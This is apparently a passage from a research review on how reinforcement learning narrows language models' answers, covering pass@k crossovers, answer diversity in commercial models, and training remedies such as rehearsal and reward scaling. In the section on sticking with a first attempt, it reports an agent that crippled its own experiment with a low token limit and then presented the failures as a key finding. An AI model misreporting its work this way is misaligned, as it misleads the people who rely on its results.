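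Few published crossovers pass this test. Yang re-examined nine public models on 1,000 problems, at the usual limits of about 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. Only one passed, narrowly, and it no longer did after a correction for testing multiple models. For the four models that Yue and colleagues had also used, the curves crossed visibly between the 25th and the 74th attempt, but three of the four did not pass.

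The token limit alone can create or hide a crossover, because an answer that runs out of space counts as wrong. Yang tested DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, against its base model on the same 1,000 problems at three limits. At 8,000 tokens, the base model ran out of space in 31% of its answers and DeepScaleR in 12%, and the curves didn't cross. At 16,000 tokens they crossed, but the difference could have been due to chance. At 32,000 tokens, where the base model ran out of space in 6% of its answers, the crossover was statistically significant.

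Yang then gave four tuned models and their base models 1,060 new competition problems, with 128 attempts each and a limit of 32,000 tokens. In the table, a lost problem is one that the base model solved at least once and the tuned model never did, and a gained problem is the reverse.

| Tuned model | Lead over base at 1 attempt | Lead at 128 attempts | Problems lost | Problems gained | Crossover established |
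|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (1.5 billion) | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | 33 | 12 | Yes |
| ProRL (1.5 billion) | +11.4 | −2.1 | 33 | 11 | Yes |
| AceReason (7 billion) | +5.3 | +0.8 | 14 | 22 | No |
| Skywork-OR1 (7 billion) | +3.7 | −0.1 | 22 | 21 | No |

The ProRL model matters most for the debate because its developers argued in 2025 that prolonged reinforcement learning on many kinds of task expands what a model can solve. It gained 11 problems here but lost three times as many. Its base model overtook it between the 12th and the 63rd attempt, so prolonged training did not prevent a crossover in competition mathematics. On 542 programming problems, however, ProRL improved on its base model at one attempt and showed no established crossover.

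Prediction 2 therefore holds for both smaller models in the table. They lose about a fifth to a quarter as much at 128 attempts as they gain at one attempt. The prediction isn't confirmed for the 7-billion-parameter models, though their curves could still cross beyond 128 attempts.

When the sample is small, failing to establish a crossover is weak evidence against one. With 1,000 problems and 256 attempts per problem, Yang's test for a loss at any k would detect a loss as small as ProRL's at the 16,000-token limit only about 21% of the time. Adding problems helps much more than adding attempts. With about a million answers in total, the test would have an 88% chance of detecting DeepScaleR's loss if it used 4,000 problems with 128 attempts each, compared with 49% for 1,000 problems with 512 attempts each.

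Yang also trained five models from one base model with 1.5 billion parameters and tested them on 3,000 new problems with up to 4,096 attempts. Four used GRPO with different settings. The fifth used supervised fine-tuning, learning to imitate given solutions to 1,405 problems. The base model overtook all four GRPO models at around 200 attempts and still led by 10 to 17 problems at 4,096, though only one of these crossovers met Yang's full standard. The supervised model stayed ahead of the base model throughout and solved 24 more problems at 4,096 attempts, in line with Yue and colleagues' result for distillation. At one attempt, however, it gained only 12 points over the base model, compared with 23 for the GRPO model whose crossover met the standard.

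### Why some problems become unsolvable

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a theoretical model in which correct answers to a problem take over during tuning if they start above a certain frequency and die out if they start below it. If a language model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight rollouts has a 92% chance of containing no correct answer, in which case it produces no update. Meanwhile, training on easier problems keeps changing the same weights, so the rare correct answer can disappear before training has sampled it often enough to reinforce it.

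Yang's data show that starting frequency can't be the whole explanation. The base model solved each of two problems from a 2024 competition in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the tuned model solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Of the 27 problems the base model had solved exactly once, the tuned model never solved 44%, but its success rate on most of the others rose several-fold. The average success rate on hard problems rose, and the crossover came from the 3% of all problems that the tuned model no longer solved.

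On these lost problems, the tuned models usually settled on one wrong answer, which made up 51% to 58% of all attempts, compared with 32% on similarly hard problems that the models could still solve. In about half the cases, that answer was also the base model's most common mistake. On one problem, where the correct answer is 179/250, the tuned model worked out the necessary correction, that certain corner regions overlap, but then abandoned it and answered 89/125 in 125 of 128 attempts.

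A checker would have penalized that answer during training, but these were test problems. Training on other problems presumably produced the tendency to give it, because all problems share the same weights. An accurate checker therefore protects a model from settling on wrong answers only where the checker is used.

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves when shared strategies must lead to a crossover. In Liu's model, a policy is a mixture of strategies, and each strategy has a fixed chance of solving each problem. Training changes only the mixture:

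new share of a strategy ∝ old share × e^(τ × f)

Here f is the strategy's average success over all problems and τ measures the amount of training. If each strategy can solve some problems that no other strategy can, every increase in pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one problem. A crossover must also occur if the hardest problems can be solved only by strategies with lower average success than the base model.

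The earlier example of a common and a rare method shows how this happens. Only the rare method ever solves hard problems, and it does so 10% of the time. If half the problems are easy, the common method averages 47.5% and the rare one 40%, so training favours the common one. If the rare method's share of attempts falls from 20% to 1%, pass@1 rises from 46.0% to 47.4%, but the chance of solving a hard problem in one attempt falls from 2% to 0.1%. Over all the problems, pass@256 falls from 99.7% to about 61%.

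If the common method also solved 10% of hard problems, switching to it wouldn't lower the success rate on them, and the curves wouldn't cross. The theorem is therefore consistent with both sides of the debate, since its conditions may hold for some models and sets of problems but not others. Liu also proves that if every problem had its own separate policy, exact training would never lower the success rate on any of them, so crossovers of this kind arise only because problems share strategies.

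Liu goes further, concluding that reinforcement learning can't expand the set of problems a model can solve, except in a specific case. That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that each strategy's success rates are fixed. In Levitt and March's terms, Liu's model includes learning which procedure to use but not getting better at it. A real language model also improves at the methods it uses, and may then solve problems on which those methods used to fail. Liu didn't train a language model to test the theorem, but applied it to Zhou's published results for a 7-billion-parameter model. On one test, the tuned model led by 14.9 points at one attempt and 3.0 at 64, but trailed by 0.8 at 256. On an easier test, the untuned model didn't overtake it within 256 attempts.

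### What pass@k can and cannot show

Lucky guesses matter more as the number of attempts grows. Many of these studies use an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would score 0.1% with one attempt, 23% with 256 and 64% with 1,024. Real models don't guess evenly, but a base model with more varied wrong answers has more chances to hit the right number by accident. In Yue and colleagues' programming results, the base models still overtook the tuned ones, even though code is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

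When each model gets one attempt, the tuned model may have an unfair advantage, because training teaches it to present answers in the form the checker requires. Chen and colleagues scored responses more leniently, accepting a correct boxed answer anywhere in the response, and the base model's scores rose on every test. Part of the improvement from tuning therefore comes from presenting answers better.

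No single value of k marks the limit of a model's ability. Yue and colleagues point out that even a program that typed random text would eventually produce a correct solution, given enough attempts. The right k depends on the use. A person who asks a question once cares about pass@1. Someone with a reliable checker and a large budget can use hundreds of attempts, but without a checker, one correct answer among 255 wrong ones is of little use.

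Results at one k are also a poor guide to results at much larger k. A model that solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts and one that solves it in 0.001% will both usually get no correct answers in 256 attempts, but in 4,096 attempts their chances of at least one success are 98% and 4%. When Yang used 256 attempts per problem to predict the results at 4,096, the best estimate put the supervised model slightly below the base model, but the supervised model was actually ahead.

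Sampling temperature is another possible explanation for crossovers. At the same temperature, a tuned model's answers vary less than a base model's, so extra attempts help it less. Yue and colleagues raised the tuned model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but remained lower than the base model's, so the loss of variety explains only part of the difference.

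Zero successes can mean that a model has lost an ability or only that it rarely succeeds. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail 256 times in a row about 8% of the time. Gains are uncertain for the same reason. If a model solves a problem zero times in 256 attempts and then once in another 256, that success had a 50% chance of falling in the later test even if the model's ability had not changed. Chen and colleagues calculate that there must be at least five successes, all in the later test, for this probability to fall below 5%.

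Yang gave ProRL 4,352 attempts at each of 22 problems that it had appeared to lose the ability to solve in an earlier test. It solved nine of them at least once, so those abilities had become rare. The other 13 remained unsolved, which suggests success rates below about 0.1%. For nine of the unsolved problems, Yang also gave ProRL the beginning of a correct solution written by the base model. ProRL never reached the right answer from the first 128 tokens, and it did so in 17% of attempts from the first 4,096, which was nearly the whole solution in most cases. Finding the right way to begin was therefore not its only difficulty.

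## How varied the answers of released models are

Researchers outside an AI company can't follow the training of its models, but they can sample the finished models' answers. d'Aliberti and colleagues did this with seven models that companies offered in September 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The models solved nearly all the ModeBench problems they attempted, but mostly repeated the same few solutions.

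### Seven commercial models on ModeBench

Each model received 1,920 problems from the first three of ModeBench's five difficulty levels, eight times each. Excluding the Python task, which one model often refused, the models solved between 97.5% and 100% of problems at each level within eight tries. Their eight answers to a problem contained between 1.35 and 2.26 different solutions on average.

The Princeton group also converted PCMD, the chance that two correct answers are different solutions, into an effective number of solutions:

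effective number = 1 ÷ (1 − PCMD)

The seven models scored between 1.17 (Claude Opus 5) and 1.47 (DeepSeek V4 Pro). A model that gave one solution 80% of the time and a second solution the other 20% would also score 1.47. The most varied small open model scored about 2.3, but it solved only 27% of its problems.

GPT-5.6 Sol was especially repetitive in graph colouring. It answered each of 128 Level 3 problems eight times, and all 1,024 answers were right, but the eight answers to a problem contained only 1.16 different colourings on average. Two answers to the same problem matched 95.1% of the time, compared with about 19% if the model had chosen evenly among the valid colourings.

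The researchers then gave GPT-5.6 Sol 512 attempts at each of 32 problems per task and level.

| Task | Different solutions found in 512 attempts (Levels 1, 2 and 3) | Known solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 2.53, 2.63, 1.72 | about 6 |
| MathIR | 1.91, 1.00, 0.97 | at least 5 |
| Python factors | 3.75, 1.44, 1.34 | 222, 336, 355 |
| PantryPlan | between 4.9 and 6.9 | 16 to 17 |

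Doubling the attempts from 256 to 512 added at most 0.27 colourings per problem, so further sampling would probably find few of the missing colourings.

d'Aliberti and colleagues summarize their results as fewer than 1.5 effective solutions out of as many as 355, but the two numbers come from different problems. The effective numbers cover only the tasks and levels where every model gave enough right answers. That excludes the Python problems at Levels 2 and 3, because Claude Opus 5 refused almost all of them, and the figure of 355 is the average for Level 3. For GPT-5.6 Sol alone, the 512-attempt test does support a comparison of this kind.

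The Python counts also exaggerate what a user loses, because the number of solutions is found by multiplying the number of possible factors for each of the four numbers. For 18, 82, 91 and 93, there are 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 solutions, but an obvious program would always return the smallest factor, and few people would want the other 31 solutions.

In MathIR, the prompt caused part of the repetition. The standard prompt at Levels 2 and 3 includes guidance on the order of operations. When the researchers removed this guidance, eight correct answers from GPT-5.6 Sol contained on average about 0.87 more distinct solutions.

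### Open-ended requests

Most requests to a chatbot have no checker that could count solutions, so Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured variety by comparing the meanings of answers. They took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, sampled 50 answers to each from each of 25 models, and converted every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two answers with nearly the same meaning have a similarity close to 1. For 79% of model-request pairs, the average similarity among the model's answers was above 0.8.

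Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

These similarity scores are hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues compare them with random pairs of answers, which score between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of those pairs answer different requests. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they score higher even if their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas scored above 0.8. Same-request pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two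 to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. Neither group collected answers from people, who might also repeat each other.

Jiang and colleagues' best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. They describe two groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Of 750 answers, 80.5% mentioned a river and 13.6% a weaver. In 2,150 answers Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 open models, the shares were 90.2% and 3.3%. One metaphor therefore dominates, and the others are rare. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

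Scientific ideas allow a stronger test because experts can judge them. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Models without a reasoning mode proposed similar ideas, while reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, proposed a wider range. Unless prompted, no model proposed that an effect might not exist, whereas human scientists did so more freely.

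### Sticking with a first attempt

A model can also be narrow within a single long task. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of these tests, in which models generally did worse on open-ended tasks than on clearly defined ones. For instance, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the failures as a key finding about what the models could do, instead of raising the limit and trying again.

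*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two agents that gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. They responded to criticism by adding caveats. Both finished with hours left and more than half their budget unspent, so a lack of resources doesn't explain why they stopped exploring.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether agents could invent a training method as good as one human researchers had recently devised. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gain.

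Lack of skill could explain much of this, since an agent that can't tell a good research direction from a bad one has little reason to switch. Persistence within a task is also different from repetition across attempts. An agent could start each attempt with a new idea and still never revise that idea during the attempt.

### What could have made the models narrow

Companies usually train a model first on a large collection of text, then on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then with reinforcement learning based on human preferences, checkers or both. Tests of finished models measure the combined effect of all three stages, so they can't show how much of the narrowness comes from reinforcement learning.

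**Shared training data.** Nearly all the models favour the river, even though different companies trained them. If each company's training had settled on a favourite answer by chance, the favourites would differ. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may use similar data or train on text that other models wrote, but they leave the cause open. Shared data could also combine with reinforcement learning. The data would make the river the most common metaphor in every base model, and the log-ratio rule would then increase its lead.

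The models agree less on ModeBench. d'Aliberti and colleagues combined four answers from each of two models and compared the mixture with eight answers from each model alone. For all 21 pairs of models, the mixture contained 0.12 to 0.27 more distinct solutions than the average of the two models. The solutions each model produces most often therefore differ somewhat, as they would if chance in training played a part.

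**Supervised fine-tuning.** *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested models trained to follow instructions. When a prompt called for an even spread over several options, the models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. In some cases, that option's logit was more than 14 above the next highest, which makes it over a million times as likely. Even a temperature of 2, which halves the gap, would leave it about 1,100 times as likely.

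The paper attributes this to instruction training, which can use both example answers and human preferences, so it doesn't single out supervised fine-tuning as the cause. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) cites two earlier works, from 2022 and 2024, on the loss of variety during fine-tuning.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), in its account of a prompting method called Verbalized Sampling, attributes the lack of variety in models' answers to typicality bias, people's tendency to prefer familiar text to unusual text when they compare answers. If that is right, the lack of variety comes from the preference data as well as the training algorithm.

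The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose raters' preference for familiar answers adds α × ln p_ref to an answer's reward, where p_ref is the answer's probability under the reference model. The best policy is then proportional to p_ref raised to the power 1 + α/β, where β is the weight of the penalty. If two equally good answers start with probabilities in a 3:1 ratio, the ratio would stay at 3:1 without the bias, but it rises to 9:1 if α equals β and to 27:1 if α is twice β.

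Evans found that scientists also gave higher ratings to ideas that resembled their own. That is consistent with typicality bias, although scientists may have good reasons for the ideas they pursue.

Reward models can narrow a policy even if raters have no such bias. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers. Reward models' scores agreed less well with the human ratings among answers that people rated about equally. Some drop is inevitable, because when the true differences are small, most of the variation in ratings is noise. But a policy trained on the scores will favour whichever answer happens to score higher, and under a weak KL penalty a small difference in score is enough to narrow the policy.

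A skilled model may repeat its answers because it follows a reliable procedure, just as a person who colours every graph by trying red first, then blue, will give the same answer each time without having forgotten the others. This could explain why the seven commercial models were both more accurate and less varied than small open ones.

**Reinforcement learning with a checker.** In Evans's study, reasoning models had a wider range of ideas than the other models. Developers typically train reasoning models with RLVR, so this result suggests that RLVR isn't the main cause of narrowness. But the two groups differ in other ways, and working through a problem gives a model more chances to arrive at a different idea.

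Switching reasoning off in a finished model doesn't settle the question either, because it changes how the model answers but not how it was trained. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that doing so raised PCMD from 0.15 to 0.36 in Grok 4.3 and from 0.29 to 0.43 in Kimi K3, but lowered it from 0.23 to 0.15 in GPT-5.6 Sol.

A better test would be to measure how varied one open model's answers to the same problems are after each stage of training. The Princeton group's training experiments cover the last stage. The small Qwen2.5 models they started with seem to be instruction-tuned versions, and these still gave varied answers. RLVR then cut their average PCMD by half or more. Larger models might lose more of the variety before RLVR.

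### When narrowness matters to users

Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 34,887 short requests that people had sent to GPT-4. About three-quarters allowed more than one good answer, but many of these users needed only one. For instance, about 24% of the open-ended requests asked for an explanation of a concept. A lack of variety does more harm in brainstorming, which 15% of the open-ended requests involved.

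People who each ask a model once won't notice that it gives many of them similar answers. If 30 pupils each asked the models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested for a metaphor about time, about 24 would get one with a river in it. A similar effect may already be present in science. Evans analysed 39 million papers and found that the range of ideas narrowed after the release of ChatGPT, though the timing alone doesn't show that language models caused it.

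Narrowness also harms people whose needs differ. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) tested a research model, trained with GRPO, that asks users questions to learn how they like a problem explained. The model put the same three questions in the same order to eight simulated users, including an engineer who wanted formal detail and an artist who wanted analogies. The second and third questions should have depended on the earlier replies, though it was reasonable to ask everyone the same first question because the model knew nothing about them.

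For a drug dose or a tax calculation, though, people want the same right answer every time. Variety can also be risky. As d'Aliberti and colleagues note, an alternative solution may pass the checker and still be dangerous or expensive to carry out.

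## Remedies tested in training, set beside those for organizations

Developers can try to keep a model's answers varied by limiting each update, changing what earns a reward, storing rare successes, adding answers from other sources, or sampling the finished model differently. Researchers have tested all five remedies, but some trials measured accuracy and others coverage, entropy or the number of solutions. A remedy that improves one measure can leave another unchanged.

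### Restraining the updates

d'Aliberti and colleagues tried six weights for the KL penalty, from 0.001 to 0.3, on a model with half a billion parameters, using the untrained model as the reference. In PantryPlan, the untrained model's answers were already varied, with a PCMD (the chance that two correct answers are different solutions) of 0.91. The strongest penalty kept PCMD at 0.93, and the model solved 82.5% of problems within eight tries. In MathIR, the same penalty left the model solving only 20.7% of problems, while a model that rehearsed its own stored successes solved 81.6%. A strong penalty preserves the reference model's variety, but also its lack of skill.

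Cui and colleagues devised Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which restrain only the tokens that do most to lower entropy. By the covariance rule, these are mostly tokens that were already likely and belong to above-average answers. Clip-Cov leaves some of them out of the update, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty only to them. *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for the open training library verl, gives the following scores for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

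| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.8 | 16.2 | 84.2 | 43.6 | 45.8 |
| Raised clip limit | 35.6 | 22.3 | 77.2 | 42.5 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 32.3 | 22.7 | 87.0 | 57.2 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 36.8 | 30.8 | 84.6 | 49.0 | 52.2 |

(AIME is an American competition with 30 problems in each set. The averages are the published ones, which differ by less than a point from the plain means of the seven scores.)

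Raising the clip limit achieved nearly all of KL-Cov's 15-point gain on AIME 2024, falling short by 1.2 points, or about a third of one problem. But the raised limit was much less reliable elsewhere, lowering the score on five of the seven tests, including by 7 points on MATH-500. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it lowered the AIME 2024 score from 21.2 to 18.1 and raised the average by only 0.2.

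KL-Cov also kept entropy at more than ten times the level where it plateaued in the ordinary run. However, the advantage of these methods may not carry over to other set-ups. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with Clip-Cov, and it averaged 42.3% on six mathematics tests, compared with 42.5% for GRPO.

Restraining the updates resembles slow socialization only loosely. March's best organizations combined slow-learning members with a fast-learning code, so dissenters had time to influence the code. In a language model, every rollout comes from the current weights, so a smaller step slows both the code and its members. KL-Cov comes somewhat closer because it restrains updates to choices that are already common and leaves updates to rare ones at full speed.

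### Changing the reward

Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by the share of the group that gave the same answer, a rule they call inverse probability scaling. Suppose five of eight rollouts give a common right answer, one gives a rare right answer, and two are wrong. The common answer's reward becomes 1 ÷ 0.625 = 1.6, and the rare one's becomes 1 ÷ 0.125 = 8. GRPO then computes advantages from these rewards as usual. To prevent extreme rewards, they also set a minimum for the share they divide by. The last column uses a minimum of 0.2.

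| Rollout | Advantage under ordinary GRPO | With inverse scaling | With a minimum share of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common right answer (five) | +0.58 | −0.17 | −0.02 |
| Rare right answer (one) | +0.58 | +2.54 | +2.34 |
| Wrong answer (two) | −1.73 | −0.85 | −1.13 |

The scaled update slightly discourages the common answer, even though it is right, and strongly reinforces the rare one. In theory, the process settles when each answer's probability is proportional to its reward. With right-or-wrong rewards, all the right answers become equally likely. With graded rewards, this can keep the average reward below the maximum. If one answer earns 1 and ten others earn 0.1 each, the best answer gets only half the probability, and the average reward is 0.55.

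Sinha and colleagues tested the rule on HypoSpace, a set of problems whose acceptable answers are all known. The table shows the share of those answers found in samples from each tuned model. Another method, FlowRL, also aims to make probability follow reward.

| Problem | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit some experiments | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
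| Logical rules that fit genetic data | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

These gains are large, and all three methods had the same sampling budget. But the effect of group size is hard to predict. With a minimum share of 0.2, the model recovered 42.0% of the causal graphs when trained with groups of eight, 43.9% with 16, 25.6% with 32 and 42.2% with 64. Sinha and colleagues explain that larger groups give better estimates of how common each answer is but also produce more extreme rewards. That doesn't explain why groups of 64 did so much better than groups of 32. The rule also requires a way to recognize when two answers are the same, and it can't help an answer missing from the group.

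Gai and colleagues avoid the need to match answers by adjusting each answer's advantage according to how unlikely the model considered it. Their method, differential smoothing, adds a bonus for right answers and subtracts a penalty for wrong ones, and both are larger for less likely answers. At their settings for the Countdown number game, a right answer with a log-probability of −20 gains 0.6, while one at −5 gains 0.15. Wrong answers with the same log-probabilities lose 0.2 and 0.05. An odd wording of a familiar solution also earns the bonus, so the method doesn't specifically protect different solutions.

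On mathematics tests, differential smoothing raised pass@1 by 0.2 to 2.9 points over GRPO, and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7. Gai and colleagues also compared the tuned models with their base model at up to 8,192 attempts. The model tuned with GRPO was 9.5 points ahead of the base model at one attempt but 3.8 behind at 8,192. The model tuned with differential smoothing was 12.7 points ahead at one attempt and still 1.6 ahead at 8,192, so the base model did not overtake it in that range.

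Another approach trains on pass@k by rewarding a set of k answers if at least one is right. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the objective is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which rises with p at a rate of k(1 − p)^(k−1). For k = 8, that rate is 5.6 when p is 5% and only 0.06 when p is 50%, so training concentrates on problems the model rarely solves.

This should improve coverage, but it does not directly protect a rare solution when a problem has several. The objective depends only on the total probability of being right, so the average update for that problem points in the same direction as before and differs only in size. d'Aliberti and colleagues prove this for MaxRL, a related method that also gives more weight to rare successes. MaxRL did help in ordinary mathematics, where coverage matters more than the number of solutions. On one set of competition problems, its pass@32 was 85.0%,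 compared with 76.7% for Dr. GRPO and 87.5% for the base model, though this was a single run.

Trials of pass@k training have had mixed results. Gai and colleagues found that a version with k = 4 raised pass@64 slightly but lowered pass@1, and training collapsed on Countdown. Li and colleagues tested two versions on picture puzzles such as finding a short route through several cities. They scored the quality of each solution against a good reference solution and counted invalid solutions as zero. GRPO scored 38.4% and the two versions scored 33.3% and 34.8%, although one of the pass@k versions produced more valid solutions than any other method.

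Li and colleagues' remedy, distribution matching, gives each rollout in a group a target share that increases with its reward, then penalizes the policy for departing from those shares. For a group with two right and two wrong rollouts, the targets at a typical setting are 37% for each right one and 13% for each wrong one. The two right rollouts have the same target even if the model assigns one a much higher probability. But if both contain the same solution, that solution gets both shares.

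Distribution matching scored 43.1% on the picture puzzles. It outscored GRPO on the text versions (43.9% to 40.1%) and on average across the six mathematics tests (44.5% to 42.5%). These measures score one solution at a time, so they show that the model found better solutions but not that it kept more of them.

March's 1991 model has no counterpart to any of these remedies, because its members never receive rewards. Levinthal and March come closer when they suggest that false feedback exaggerating the value of exploration can free an organization from a competency trap. Inverse scaling similarly exaggerates value when it gives a reward of 8 for an answer worth 1.

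### Remembering rare successes

Re:Max, a method from d'Aliberti and colleagues, stores one correct example of each distinct solution the model finds to a training problem, up to 16 per problem. Every update trains the model to make one problem's stored examples more likely, weighting them equally. Re:Max adds this rehearsal to MaxRL, and a version called Re:Dr adds it to Dr. GRPO.

In a simplified model with k stored solutions, rehearsal changes each solution's logit in proportion to 1/k − p, where p is the solution's current probability. With two stored solutions at probabilities of 95% and 1%, rehearsal lowers the first logit in proportion to 0.45 and raises the second in proportion to 0.49. Ordinary training has almost no effect on the second solution, because that solution rarely appears in a rollout. d'Aliberti and colleagues prove that no stored solution can disappear in this model.

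Three models were trained on the five ModeBench tasks, usually with five runs per combination. The table gives the average improvement over the same training without rehearsal.

| Model | Re:Dr: pass@8 | Re:Dr: PCMD | Re:Max: pass@8 | Re:Max: PCMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | +33.7 points | +0.29 | +30.7 points | +0.30 |
| Falcon3, 1 billion | +44.2 | +0.27 | +13.3 | +0.05 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | +27.9 | +0.13 | +15.4 | +0.09 |

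Rehearsal added 2.4% to the time spent on updates and 1.1% to the total running time. The stored examples took up at most 444 kilobytes, whereas a separate reference model for a KL penalty would take one to six gigabytes.

Much of Re:Dr's benefit comes from storing even one success per problem. Keeping only one solution per problem raised pass@8 from 44.4% to 70.7%, compared with 79.6% for full Re:Dr. This restricted version achieved three-quarters of the full method's gain in pass@8 and 58% of its gain in PCMD. The method of replay also matters. RLEP, an earlier method, replays successes as often as they occurred. When it used the model's own past successes, it achieved only about 35% of Re:Dr's gain in PCMD.

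Rehearsal also helped in ordinary mathematics, where the checker can't distinguish one correct argument from another, so the program stores only one example per problem. On OlympiadBench, pass@32 fell from 62.8% for the base model to 54.6% after Dr. GRPO, but only to 62.0% after Re:Dr. Adding rehearsal to MaxRL made little difference on such tests, perhaps because MaxRL already gives extra weight to rare successes.

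The method cannot store a solution that the model has never found. In MathIR, where the model found few alternatives, PCMD was only about 0.02 even with Re:Dr. In a trial on 21 human-written programming problems, rehearsal raised the share of correct training rollouts by just 1.4 points, though the share rose in nine of ten matched pairs of runs.

A stored example is the closest thing in training to one of March's slow learners, specifically a member with a socialization rate of zero, who keeps a view however unpopular it becomes. Rehearsing stored examples equally also gives a view held by one member as much influence as a view held by forty. The main difference is that a checker has confirmed every stored example, whereas March's dissenters are often wrong.

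### Bringing in outside variety

None of the trials described here directly tested Prediction 4, that bringing in less-trained variety, such as rollouts from the base model, would raise the final level.

Re:Max comes closest, because it keeps training the model on examples that may come from much earlier versions of itself. The large gains in pass@8 show that old successes can raise the final level. But Re:Max stores only correct answers, so it adds successful practice as well as variety. When d'Aliberti and colleagues compared equal rehearsal with rehearsal by frequency, the extra variety changed pass@8 by 1 point, with a margin of about 13 points either way. So the prediction has some support, but nobody has shown that variety itself caused the gain.

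Resetting the reference model, as DeepSeek did, lets the policy move further from the base model but adds no new answers, so it is not equivalent to staff turnover. The equivalent of recruiting from outside would be training on data from another source, such as the teacher's solutions that helped to raise coverage in Cai and colleagues' trial. But a teacher is more like an expert consultant than one of March's recruits, who know less than the people they replace.

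Another option is to train one model to play several roles. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) has a model answer each prompt in six roles, each assigned by the instruction "You are role" followed by a number. A role earns a larger diversity reward the more its answer differs in meaning from the most similar of the other five. The answer must also pass a quality threshold based on five answers from the untrained model. Without that threshold and penalties for excessive length or switching languages, the model could earn the reward with answers that are merely strange.

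When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the 8-billion-parameter model named 18 different shades before training and 40 afterwards. Its average score on seven tests of general ability also rose by 10.3 points. Without the role instruction, the model gives a single ordinary answer, so a user who wants one fact doesn't have to read six versions of it.

These roles resemble the semi-isolated subgroups in Fang, Lee and Schilling's simulation in that each can specialize in a different part of the problem. But the roles share all their weights and are rewarded for differing, whereas the subgroups stay different because ideas spread slowly between them. A closer counterpart would be several models that train separately and occasionally exchange their best answers.

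Mixing answers from finished models requires no training. The mixtures of commercial models described earlier always contained more distinct solutions than the average of the two models, but they were estimated to contain more than either model alone in only ten of the 21 pairs. In the other eleven, a user limited to eight answers would have got at least as many distinct solutions by asking only the more varied model.

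### Changing only the sampling

Raising the temperature makes a model choose less likely tokens more often. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested this on the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning mode off. As the temperature rose from 0 to 2, the share of answers that were correct fell from 62.1% to 55.9%, but pass@8 rose from 65.6% to 79.4%. The average number of different solutions in eight answers rose from 0.67 to 1.15.

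March's competition for first place has the same trade-off between average and best results. With language models, accepting a lower average for a better top answer is worthwhile only if someone can pick out the right answer among the eight.

Raising the temperature lowers accuracy much more in some models than in others. An increase from 1 to 1.5 lowered Grok 4.3's accuracy by only about 2 points, and any gain in variety was small enough to be due to chance. The same increase lowered Kimi K3's accuracy from 96.6% to 21.3%, because most of its answers ran on until they reached the length limit. In the small ModeBench models, a higher temperature didn't bring back lost solutions.

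Users can also prompt a model for variety. In Verbalized Sampling, the model describes a range of possible answers along with their probabilities, and in String Seed of Thought, it uses a random string to guide its choice. In the shades-of-blue test, the same model produced 16 different shades with String Seed of Thought and 18 without it.

When d'Aliberti and colleagues removed an option from a task, models trained with rehearsal usually recovered better than those trained without it. But on PantryPlan, a ModeBench task, the model trained without rehearsal recovered better when the prompt asked for diverse answers. It could evidently still produce alternatives there, although it rarely did so unasked. In an organization, the equivalent would be asking the existing staff for more proposals, which helps only if they have ideas they haven't mentioned.

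### When more entropy helps and when it runs away

Several of these remedies preserve entropy on the assumption that this will also preserve useful variety. Gai and colleagues tested that assumption by adding a general entropy bonus, which rewards uncertainty in right and wrong answers alike. They also measured the average number of different correct solutions in samples of 200 problems per task.

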